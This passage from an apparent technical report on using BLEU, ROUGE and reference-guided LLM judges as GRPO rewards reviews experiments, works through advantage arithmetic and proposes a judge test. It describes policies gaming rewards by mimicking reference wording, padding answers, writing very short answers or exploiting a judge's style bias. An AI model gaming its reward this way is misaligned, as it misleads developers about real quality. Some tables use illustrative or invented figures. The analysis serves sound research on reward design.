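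The BLEU reward and fine-tuning had different effects on style. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 686 tokens per answer and used Markdown formatting in 71% of answers, while the fine-tuned version averaged 947 tokens and used Markdown in 48%. Without the same figures for the reference answers to these prompts, we can't tell which model was closer to their style.

### Which explanations the experiments separate

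The BLEUBERI runs differed from the old summarisation runs in many ways. The models were stronger, the references may have been better, the training was short and the answers had a length limit. The reward was also a different metric, BLEU, which usually penalises padding and had done little harm even in the older translation experiments. Chang and colleagues ran smaller experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,000 prompts each, that separate some of these explanations.

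The choice of prompts made the largest difference. Training on the hardest 1,000 prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which is slightly below the untrained model. Prompts counted as easy if the model's answer already overlapped heavily with the reference, so rewarding more overlap did not help.

Training with references from o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 gave average scores between 41.2 and 42.9. Llama is by far the weakest of these models, but its references did slightly better than DeepSeek's. Across the models that wrote references, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with people and the trained model's score was only 0.34. The experiments didn't use deliberately bad references, so they don't show how bad a reference can be before the reward stops working.

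**Length of the references.** References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than most of the others, gave only 34.6. They were also the longest, averaging 670 tokens, more than the policy was allowed to write. With a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 400-token answer by 0.51 and that of a 500-token answer by 0.71. The longer answer therefore earns 40% more reward for the same n-gram precision, and the policy may learn mainly to write more. In the preference test, BLEU also agreed with people less often when the references and answers differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). Anyone using BLEU as a reward should therefore check that the references are about as long as a good answer needs to be.

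**Number of references.** With several references, BLEU gives credit for a phrase that occurs in any of them, so the reward depends less on matching one writer's wording. Training with five references scored 44.2, higher than with any single set written by one model but lower than the 45.3 from the Tulu 3 references alone. The five included the Tulu 3 references, so the result doesn't show that using more references helped.

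Chang and colleagues did not vary the length cap on its own. In one experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the average fell to 38.6, but that run also required the model to reason before answering. They also never compared a weak starting model with a strong one on the same references. The best evidence on that comparison comes from other groups.

### When the starting model already follows instructions

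*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included GRPO with BLEU as a baseline for its own reward. The training used 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, references from GPT-4o mini and a limit of 1,024 tokens. On five benchmarks, BLEU raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score from 11.6 to 31.6, compared with 36.3 for fine-tuning and 37.3 for a reward model. BLEU was again much better than no training, but it lagged further behind the alternatives than in BLEUBERI, perhaps partly because the prompts were chosen at random.

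Training with BLEU as the reward lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, from 40.9 to 39.4. Fine-tuning on the same references raised it to 43.1, so the model could still improve by learning from them, but the BLEU reward did not produce that improvement.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, and used ROUGE-L as the reward. Their references were weaker, and came from Reddit, an older OpenAI model and the web. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for a smaller one. Fine-tuning the larger model on the same references led to a much lower rating of 2.59. Four of the researchers also rated answers without knowing which model had written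 them, and their average for the larger model was slightly higher after ROUGE training, at 3.31 against 3.21. The share of repeated word pairs in its answers nearly doubled, from 4.7% to 8.6%. But the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the model had not come much closer to the references, and copying probably didn't cause whatever damage there was.

These runs suggest that much of BLEUBERI's gain came from teaching base models to answer the request at all. Overlap with a decent reference is a good signal for that, because an answer on the right subject shares more words with the reference than an off-topic one. Once a model reliably does so, more of the remaining differences in overlap come from wording.

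A translation experiment comes closer to reference mimicry. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO, using BLEU and a check on the output format as the reward. For Chinese to English, the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score rose from 18.23 to 23.56, but two learned metrics of translation quality fell, COMETKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. COMETKiwi does not use a reference, so it does not directly reward matching the reference's wording. After a single pass through about 13,000 examples, the model's translations had moved closer to the references but apparently got worse. For English to Chinese, all three scores rose. Nobody rated the translations by hand, so the evidence that quality fell comes only from the learned metrics. Still, the result shows that a modern model and a short run do not guarantee that quality will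 rise with BLEU.

### Training on one overlap metric and testing on others

If a higher overlap score always meant a better answer, the choice of overlap metric for training should matter little. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, using a 2-billion-parameter IBM model that takes a recording and answers questions about it in text. They trained the model with five different metrics as the reward and scored each version on all five. The table shows three of these metrics, including METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word as well as exact matches.

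| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Every reward improved the starting model on every metric. Each produced the best score on its own metric, but usually did worse than other rewards on the remaining metrics. The ROUGE-L reward, for example, scored only half a point higher than the BLEU reward on ROUGE-L, but 7 points lower on BLEU and 9 lower on METEOR. Part of what each model learned was therefore specific to its reward's formula. Answer length may contribute, because BLEU penalises short answers and METEOR gives extra weight to covering the whole reference, but Elmakies and colleagues do not report lengths. BLEU was the best all-round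 choice of the five, but all the scores measure similarity to the references, so the comparison can't show whether any of the rewards made the answers more correct.

### What a longer run would have to show

Chang and colleagues list training time among the things they did not fully explore. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries more and more strongly for ROUGE, quality rose at first and then fell, so a single test at the end of a short run doesn't show whether quality is still rising or already falling. In BLEUBERI, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3 and training on the 5,000 hardest gave 44.6, which hints that more training may have stopped helping. But the extra prompts were also easier, which could explain the result even if longer training does no harm.

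A longer training run would be more informative if the developers saved the model at intervals and measured each version's BLEU score and its accuracy on questions with known answers. It would be strong evidence of mimicry if BLEU kept rising after accuracy stopped improving, but mimicry would be much less of a concern if both levelled off together, at least for that model and that kind of task. The BLEU scores would have to come from prompts outside the training set. Jiang and colleagues found that, on training prompts but not on new ones, a fine-tuned model's answers overlapped more with the references than answers from their own method did. They did not make the same comparison for their BLEU-trained model.

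The run should also allow answers well beyond 512 tokens, to see whether the policy starts to pad them. It should include mathematics, where BLEU did poorly in the preference test. It may need a KL penalty to finish, because training without one became unstable in Elmakies and colleagues' experiments, especially on larger datasets.

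## How a slight preference for resemblance becomes a training signal

BLEU and ROUGE reward resemblance by design, while a reference-guided judge should reward correctness. Even a good judge, though, may give a little credit for sounding like the reference. Because GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, that small credit can determine which rollouts the policy learns from when all of them are equally correct.

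### A score in two parts

Suppose a judge scores each rollout like this:

score = 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × resemblance

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Resemblance runs from 0 to 1 and covers wording, structure and length. The weights are illustrative, not taken from a real judge. Many developers would be happy with such a judge, because a wrong answer never scores above 0.1 and a right one never scores below 0.9.

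GRPO then turns the scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The table applies this to two groups of four rollouts. Both groups have the same four resemblance values, but two of the answers in the second group are wrong.

| Group | Correct? | Resemblance | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | 0.2 | 0.92 | −1.34 |
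| | Yes | 0.4 | 0.94 | −0.45 |
| | Yes | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| | Yes | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Mixed | Yes | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| | Yes | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| | No | 0.4 | 0.04 | −1.02 |
| | No | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.98 |

In the mixed group, correctness dominates. Both right answers become more likely, and resemblance makes only a small difference between them. In the all-correct group, resemblance alone sets the update, and the policy learns to avoid two correct answers because they sound less like the reference. Raising resemblance from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.13 to the advantage in the mixed group and 2.68 in the all-correct group, about twenty times as much. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which makes all these advantages 13% smaller.)

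A smaller weight on resemblance would not help in the all-correct group. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.9 that all four answers share. The weight of 0.1 then scales both the remaining differences and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels, and a weight of 0.01 would give almost exactly the same advantages. The small discrepancy arises because most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a paper on training models to recommend films, books and music, give this constant as 0.0001. With that value, even a weight of 0.001 would leave the top answer with an advantage of 0.93.

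### Easy prompts and prompts nobody solves

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, all G rollouts are right or all are wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). With eight rollouts, this is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. Resemblance should therefore decide more of the updates as the policy gets better at its training prompts.

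The same happens on prompts that the policy almost never solves. Four wrong answers with the resemblance values in the table would score 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and would get the same advantages as the four correct answers. The policy would then learn to give wrong answers in the reference's style.

Groups like these are common. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt. Every rollout in the group earned the same reward in 58.8% of the steps, and this share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. The reward came from a rule, so the policy learned nothing about the task from these groups. If the judge above had scored them, most would have pushed the policy towards the references.

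The Olmo 3 developers discarded groups with identical rewards, but that filter would keep the all-correct group, because its scores range from 0.92 to 0.98. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, drops prompts for which the policy's sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. That would remove the group, but it requires a measure of correctness separate from the judge's score.

Experiments with two known rewards suggest that the weights can matter less than developers expect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the full score for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first fell. With a larger model, they cut the weight on length to 0.75 and then to 0.5. Under GRPO, the share of overlong answers on a hard test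 moved by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to length being the easier goal. Weights also cancel in groups where all answers are equally correct, which would have a similar effect, but their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

*MemHarness* (2026), a method for training agents that use a memory, has an even more lopsided reward than the illustration. It gives 10 points for completing the task and at most 0.1 for correct format, so that format does not overshadow the task. But when every attempt in a group succeeds, format alone determines the update. This is harmless when the developers want that format.

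### Coarser scores and no division

A yes-or-no verdict or a coarser scale can hide small differences in resemblance. The next table shows how several changes would affect the all-correct group.

| Change | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Round to the nearest tenth | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Round to the nearest quarter | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
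| "Yes" from 0.5 upwards | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Yes" from 0.95 upwards | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 |

Rounding removes the signal only if all the correct answers get the same mark. If they fall on different sides of a rounding boundary, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the gap again, however small it is. A yes-or-no verdict works well when the cutoff lies between right and wrong answers, but a strict cutoff can separate correct answers by style.

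A yes-or-no judge's verdict can also be biased toward resemblance. If the judge accepts three correct answers and rejects a fourth because of its unusual wording, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each. Resemblance affects fewer groups under a yes-or-no verdict, but each wrongful rejection has a large effect on the policy.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared yes-or-no and graded scores for training Qwen3 models to make fewer false claims. A language model checked each response against web documents, without a reference answer. When the checker marked only whether a response contained a contradiction, false claims fell and general quality did not decline. When it rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles of response. A yes-or-no format did not by itself remove sensitivity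 to style, which remained when they converted VeriScore, the claim-checking score, into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 0.5.

Some developers are moving towards finer scores. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) averages the grades from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that a judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 90% to grade 5 and 10% to grade 4, the rating becomes 4.9 instead of 5. This reflects the judge's confidence, but it would also keep a slight preference for resemblance that a whole-number grade would hide. The paper's judges used rubrics without reference answers, so its experiment doesn't test for that preference.

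*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed leaving out the division for a different reason, which is that the division gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved. With right-or-wrong rewards, the extra weight is modest. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one rollout differs from the rest and 0.5 when the group splits evenly, so the division weights one group at most 1.51 times as heavily as the other. With fractional scores the difference can be far larger, as with the factor of twenty above.

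Without the division, the largest advantage in the all-correct group is 0.03, while the advantages in the mixed group are between 0.42 and 0.48 in size. Resemblance is still the only signal in the all-correct group, so many small updates in the same direction could add up, but each is much weaker than an update for correctness.

Experiments suggest that this matters in practice. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model. Leaving out the division raised its win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. They argue that the division magnifies errors in the reward when the responses are close in quality. In mathematics, where the rewards were right-or-wrong, leaving out the division made little difference.

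In the other experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, although correctness improved about as much in both cases. They see this as a sign of unstable training. The same result would also be expected if the division had been giving the smaller reward most of its influence. Removing the division would then be harmful when the smaller reward is for a required format, but helpful when it is for unwanted resemblance.

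### What the arithmetic assumes about the judge

The advantages, the cancelling of the weights and the effects of rounding are arithmetic, and so is the share of unanimous groups if the rollouts are independent. But the score is an assumption. A real judge might give no credit for resemblance, or give it only when unsure whether an answer is right. The next section describes how to test this. Resemblance might also correlate with qualities that a right-or-wrong mark misses, such as a clearer explanation, in which case learning to resemble the reference would partly be an improvement.

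The illustration also leaves out noise. A judge may score the same answer differently each time, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that such errors directly affect the gap between a rollout's score and its group's mean. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores in the all-correct group would cut the average advantage of the answer most like the reference by about half. But random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, while a preference for resemblance pushes the same way each time, so noise should slow the copying without stopping it.

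### The policy can copy only what it can predict

The policy isn't given the references, so it can't copy from them directly. When a rollout happens to use a phrase from the reference, its higher score makes the phrase slightly more likely on this prompt and on similar ones. Later updates strengthen the phrase if other references also use it, but mostly not otherwise. In a single pass over the training data, the policy should therefore learn features of the references that are predictable from the prompt, such as the usual length for that kind of question, the layout, the tone and stock phrases. This is an inference from how the training works, and the overlap measurements described later in the report could confirm it.

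The policy can raise its expected resemblance, which is its average resemblance to all the references that might go with the prompt, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the reference for the coat problem has one of three equally likely wordings. The table gives resemblance as F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

| Answer | "The coat now costs $75" | "The coat costs $75" | "The price is now $75" | Average |
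|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The coat now costs $75" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| "The coat costs $75" | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| "The price is now $75" | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| "The coat now costs $80" (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| "It is $75 now" | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The policy would do best to use the first wording every time, even though two-thirds of the references are worded differently. This is because the first wording has the most in common with the other two. The wrong answer in typical wording also has a higher expected resemblance to the reference than the correct answer in unusual wording.

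Li, Jiang and colleagues studied a real case with the same structure: film recommendations on Reddit. An average of 5.3 people had answered each request, and the standard method rewarded the model for naming titles from one person's answer, chosen at random. The expected reward for a title is then the share of people who named it, so a popular suggestion has a higher expected reward than an unusual one, however well the unusual one fits the request. The choice of reference answer accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and the policy had no way to predict that choice.

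"Typical" can mean different things for different prompts. With the Olmo 3 references, for example, a policy that could recognise exam questions might learn the experts' style for those and GPT-4.1's style for the rest.

However, answers becoming more alike does not prove copying. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO and a reward model that used no references, and the number of clearly different answers it gave to the same prompt still fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on average.

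### Repeated passes and the KL penalty

A policy gains from memorising a prompt's reference only if the same question comes up again. Many runs go through their prompts several times. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, made three passes with a language model grading the answers against rubrics. In a reference-guided run with three passes and eight rollouts per prompt, each reference would affect 24 scores. On the second and third passes, the policy would start from the wording that had scored best before, so it could move closer to a particular reference by trial and error.

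Twenty-four scores are too few to recover a long text, and training can only reinforce phrases that the policy happens to write. The policy could more easily learn that one question has an unusually long reference, or that the reference mentions a certain example. The risk grows with the number of passes, and methods such as the one in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) are designed to allow many passes over the same data.

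There is some evidence that models memorise during this stage of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though this doesn't show that a policy can reconstruct a reference it never saw. *RLoop* (2025) describes runs in which reward on training prompts increasingly outpaced performance on new ones. If resemblance to the reference also rose more on training prompts than on new ones, memorisation would be a likely cause.

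A KL penalty restrains copying along with every other change to the policy. With the penalty, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the penalty's strength. Without GRPO's division, the best policy for this goal has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

With β at 0.1, a correct answer gains a factor of e^9, about 8,100, over a wrong one with the same resemblance. An answer gains a factor of only e^0.6, about 1.8, when its resemblance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A strong penalty thus reduces the effect of a slight preference much more than it reduces the effect of correctness. With β at 0.01, however, the same rise in resemblance gains a factor of about 400. Chen and colleagues used still lower values, 0.001 and 0.003. At 0.001, their policy exploited the reward by writing very short answers, while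 at 0.003 its answers stayed informative.

GRPO's division weakens this protection. In the all-correct group, it turns a score difference of 0.06 into an advantage difference of 2.68, so the penalty must counteract a much stronger push. A reward for correctness alone would produce no push in such a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

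Liu, Chen and colleagues justify leaving the penalty out when the reward is a rule. They explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and that a rule doesn't need this protection. Their reason doesn't apply to a reference-guided judge, which is not a rule. But if developers have already fine-tuned the starting model on the references, the penalty will help preserve whatever style the model picked up from them.

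## Instructing the judge and testing it before training

The prompt's instructions for using the reference affect how much credit a judge gives for resemblance. Developers can compare prompts before training by having the judge grade answers that people have already marked. Most such comparisons measure only how often the judge agrees with people, but a judge can agree often and still favour the reference's wording.

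### What to ask the judge

When Zheng and colleagues proposed reference-guided grading in 2023, they also tried having GPT-4 reason step by step, without a reference, before grading the maths answers. It then accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 20 trials, fewer than with the ordinary prompt but twice as many as with a reference.

A developer can instruct the judge in four main ways. The judge can look for the answer most similar to the reference, or use the reference to check facts while judging overall quality. It can also rate each answer on a scale, with the reference as an example of a good answer, or judge only whether each answer is correct.

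A judge has the least reason to consider style when it is asked only whether an answer is correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trained a small grader that needs little compute, gave a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a question, an answer and a reference, and asked it whether the answer was correct. Eleven people made 3,212 judgements on a random sample and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mainly on answers worded differently from the reference. A reward based only on correctness also gives the policy no credit for a good explanation.

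Kumar and colleagues found that telling the judge what the task required reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other information they added to the prompt. A judge that doesn't know the requirements might infer them from the reference and treat its length or layout as required. If the task has a source document, the developer can show the judge passages from it instead of a reference summary. In the same experiments, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source.

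### Similarity or quality: RefMatch and RefEval

Shi and colleagues compared two prompts for judges, one about similarity to the reference and the other about quality. They used 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets in which people had chosen the better output. Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, judged every pair in both orders, mostly with references written by GPT-4o.

Under RefMatch, the similarity prompt, shared words or formatting don't count as a match if the output doesn't meet the instruction's requirements. RefEval, the quality prompt, describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and tells the judge to check the outputs' facts against it. It also favours closeness to the reference and discourages content that goes beyond it, so it rewards resemblance too, though less directly than RefMatch.

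The table shows how often the judges chose the output that people preferred, averaged over the five datasets. The two older prompts include a reference but little instruction on how to use it.

| Prompt | 11 open judges | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Older prompt with a reference (LLMBar-Ref) | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Older prompt with a reference (HREF-Ref) | 74.8% | 84.8% |
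| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |

For the open judges, adding a reference hardly helped unless the prompt explained how to use it. RefMatch came within 1.4 points of RefEval, so in most of these pairs the better output must also have been closer to the reference. But with GPT-4o as the judge, RefMatch did worse than using no reference. GPT-4o could often recognise the better output by itself, and being told to judge similarity may have led it to reject good outputs that differed from the reference. It had also written the references, so they gave it little new information.

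The figures don't show whether RefEval helped the open judges by having them check facts, by having them prefer the output closer to the reference, or both. Shi and colleagues don't describe a variant that keeps the fact check but drops the two instructions about closeness. A developer worried about copying could try that variant first.

References did help judges see past superficial polish. One of the datasets, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which the worse output has an appealing feature such as an engaging tone or better formatting. The open judges chose correctly 67.8% of the time without a reference and 74.9% with RefEval. But the worse outputs weren't designed to resemble the reference, so the result doesn't show that judges using RefEval would resist outputs that mimic it.

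Weaker judges gained the most from RefEval, which raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5% but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. The open judges also agreed with one another more often with a reference (81.4% of cases) than without one (76.6%). Some of that extra agreement may come from a shared preference for outputs like the reference. If so, averaging scores from judges that all see the same reference wouldn't remove that preference.

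Comparing pairs suits DPO, which Shi and colleagues went on to use for training. GRPO needs a score for each rollout, so their test of RefEval as a rating from 1 to 5 is more relevant to it. They counted the output with the higher rating as the judge's choice. Adding the reference raised the open judges' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. But the open judges did worse than when they compared the outputs directly, perhaps because two outputs often get the same rating on a five-point scale.

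Llama-3.1-70B judged more accurately with good references, but weak ones hardly helped. Its accuracy on four of the datasets was 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 83.4% with references from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with none. Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker judge, got most of the benefit even from the weak references. Its accuracy was 71.0% without references, 73.1% with the weak ones and 73.5% with GPT-4o's. In another experiment, an expert improved 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But Shi and colleagues had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so its accuracy on them could hardly have fallen.

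### What judges do with a wrong reference

When a reference is wrong, a judge has to either follow it or rely on its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues deliberately created this conflict, and GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference on science questions fell to 49.8%, as described earlier. That figure averages over correct answers, which a judge following the wrong reference should reject, and wrong answers that match the reference, which it should accept.

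The table shows how often four judges accepted each kind. For a random swap, Lee and colleagues replaced the correct reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote an error a person might make, such as saying Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

| Judge | Random swap: correct answers accepted | Random swap: matching wrong answers accepted | Plausible swap: correct answers accepted | Plausible swap: matching wrong answers accepted |
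|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |

With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. GPT-5 followed the reference, while the Llama and Qwen judges often accepted a correct answer that contradicted it. When the wrong reference was plausible, all four judges accepted most of the wrong answers that matched it. Mistakes in real datasets are more likely to be plausible than random, so a developer should expect the judge to reward many answers that repeat them.

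Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 48.7 percentage points lower with wrong references than with correct ones. An instruction to base the verdict only on the reference narrowed this gap to 34.1 points, but having GPT-4o reason before its verdict widened it to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had explicitly overruled the reference. With plausible swaps, reasoning instead narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

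An experiment on marking physics answers seems at first to contradict these results. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5 to school and university textbook questions. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the official solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, another of the five markers, created the false solutions by making a simple change to the official answer, such as doubling the main number, flipping its sign or shifting it by a factor of ten.

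The table compares the average of the five models' marks with the marks people gave. The error is a share of the marks available, and a rank correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked the answers in the same order as people.

| What the markers saw | Mean error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Official solution | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False solution | 0.316 | 0.772 |

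The official solution made the marks more accurate, and the false solution made them much less accurate than they were with no solution. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, models with the false solution took away between about 29% and 60% of the marks, depending on the model. The prompt allowed credit for a correct alternative method, but it also told the models to mark strictly against the solution.

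Lee and colleagues conclude that judges often ignore the reference, while Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges defer to it. The two conclusions mostly concern different kinds of answers. GPT-4o's largest failure in Lee and colleagues' experiment was rejecting wrong answers that matched a wrong reference. Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment probably contained few such answers, because GPT-3.5 had not written its answers to fit the false solutions. Both experiments also tested correct answers against a wrong reference. On these, GPT-4o and GPT-5 deferred to the reference as the physics markers did, but the Llama and Qwen judges, which are older than the physics markers, did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the correct answers after random swaps and 93.7% after plausible ones, and GPT-5 rejected even more.

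So if a reference is wrong, correct answers are likely to go unrewarded. Wrong answers that match it will often be rewarded, especially if the error is plausible or the judge follows references as closely as GPT-5 did. A judge that follows references that closely is a good choice only if the developer has checked them.

### Why overall agreement can mislead

Yeadon and colleagues describe the rank order as intact under false solutions, since the correlation fell only to 0.772. This is less reassuring for GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, because their correlation compares answers to 1,151 different questions. If a false solution led the judge to give zero to every answer to one question, right or wrong, the policy would learn nothing from that group, yet the correlation across all the questions could still be high.

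Accurate marks on average are not enough either. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark physics essays out of 100. Without guidance, the models' marks averaged 52.4, compared with 66.3 for the human markers. With a marking scheme and five sets of marked examples, the models' average rose to 64.0, and their error fell to between a third and an eighth of its previous level. But the order in which they ranked the essays still had almost no relation to the order given by the human marks. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so moving every mark closer to the human average would not improve the training signal. However, the human markers barely agreed with one another about the order, so we can't tell from these essays whether the models' order was wrong.

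The score attached to a reference can also change the judge's ratings. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models rate responses from 1 to 5, using a description of each score. Adding a reference labeled "Score 5" changed between 35% and 49% of the ratings. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% of ratings, while just reversing the order of the score descriptions changed about 24%.

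Most of the judges rated more accurately with the reference than without it, and references labeled 5 gave the best results overall. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 judges tended to score the responses close to that label. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had written the lower-scoring references to match their labels in quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label or the text caused this.

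If a judge gives most rollouts nearly the same score, the remaining differences may come largely from noise or resemblance to the reference, and GRPO would enlarge them when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A developer who uses a rating scale should therefore give the reference full marks, and use only references that deserve them. Even then, a rollout better than the reference can't score higher than it.

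### A test with four kinds of answer

None of these experiments varied correctness and resemblance separately. A developer can do so with four answers to each question: a correct and a wrong answer worded much like the reference, and a correct and a wrong answer worded very differently. For the coat problem, the reference was "The coat now costs $75. The rise takes it from $80 to $100, and the cut then removes 25% of $100, which is $25." The four answers could be as follows.

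| | Close to the reference | Far from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The coat now costs $75. The rise takes it from $80 to $100, and the cut then takes off 25% of $100, which is $25." | "Seventy-five dollars, because adding a quarter makes it one hundred and a quarter of that then comes off." |
| Wrong | "The coat now costs $80. The rise takes it from $80 to $100, and the cut then takes off 25% of $80, which is $20." | "Eighty dollars, because adding a quarter makes it one hundred and a quarter of the original price then comes off." |

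Both wrong answers make the same mistake, taking the cut from the original price, so a gap between their scores can't reflect a difference in how serious the mistakes are. The two correct answers also give the same steps as each other. The far answers here are shorter and use one sentence instead of two, so the test measures the combined effect of wording, structure and length. If that effect is large, further versions of the test can change one feature at a time.

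The questions should come from the training set, and someone should check that the references are correct. A language model can write most of the answers, but a person needs to confirm that rewording hasn't changed whether they are correct. Existing collections can supply some of the material, such as the one released with *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), which contains model answers labeled for correctness, including answers to finance questions. The developer would still need to rewrite such answers into versions that are close to the reference's wording and versions that are far from it.

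Suppose a developer runs the test on 200 questions with two prompts for the same judge. These average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented.

| Answers | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, close | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Correct, far | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Wrong, close | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Wrong, far | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The effect of correctness is the average score of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. The effect of resemblance is the average score of the close answers minus that of the far ones. For prompt A:

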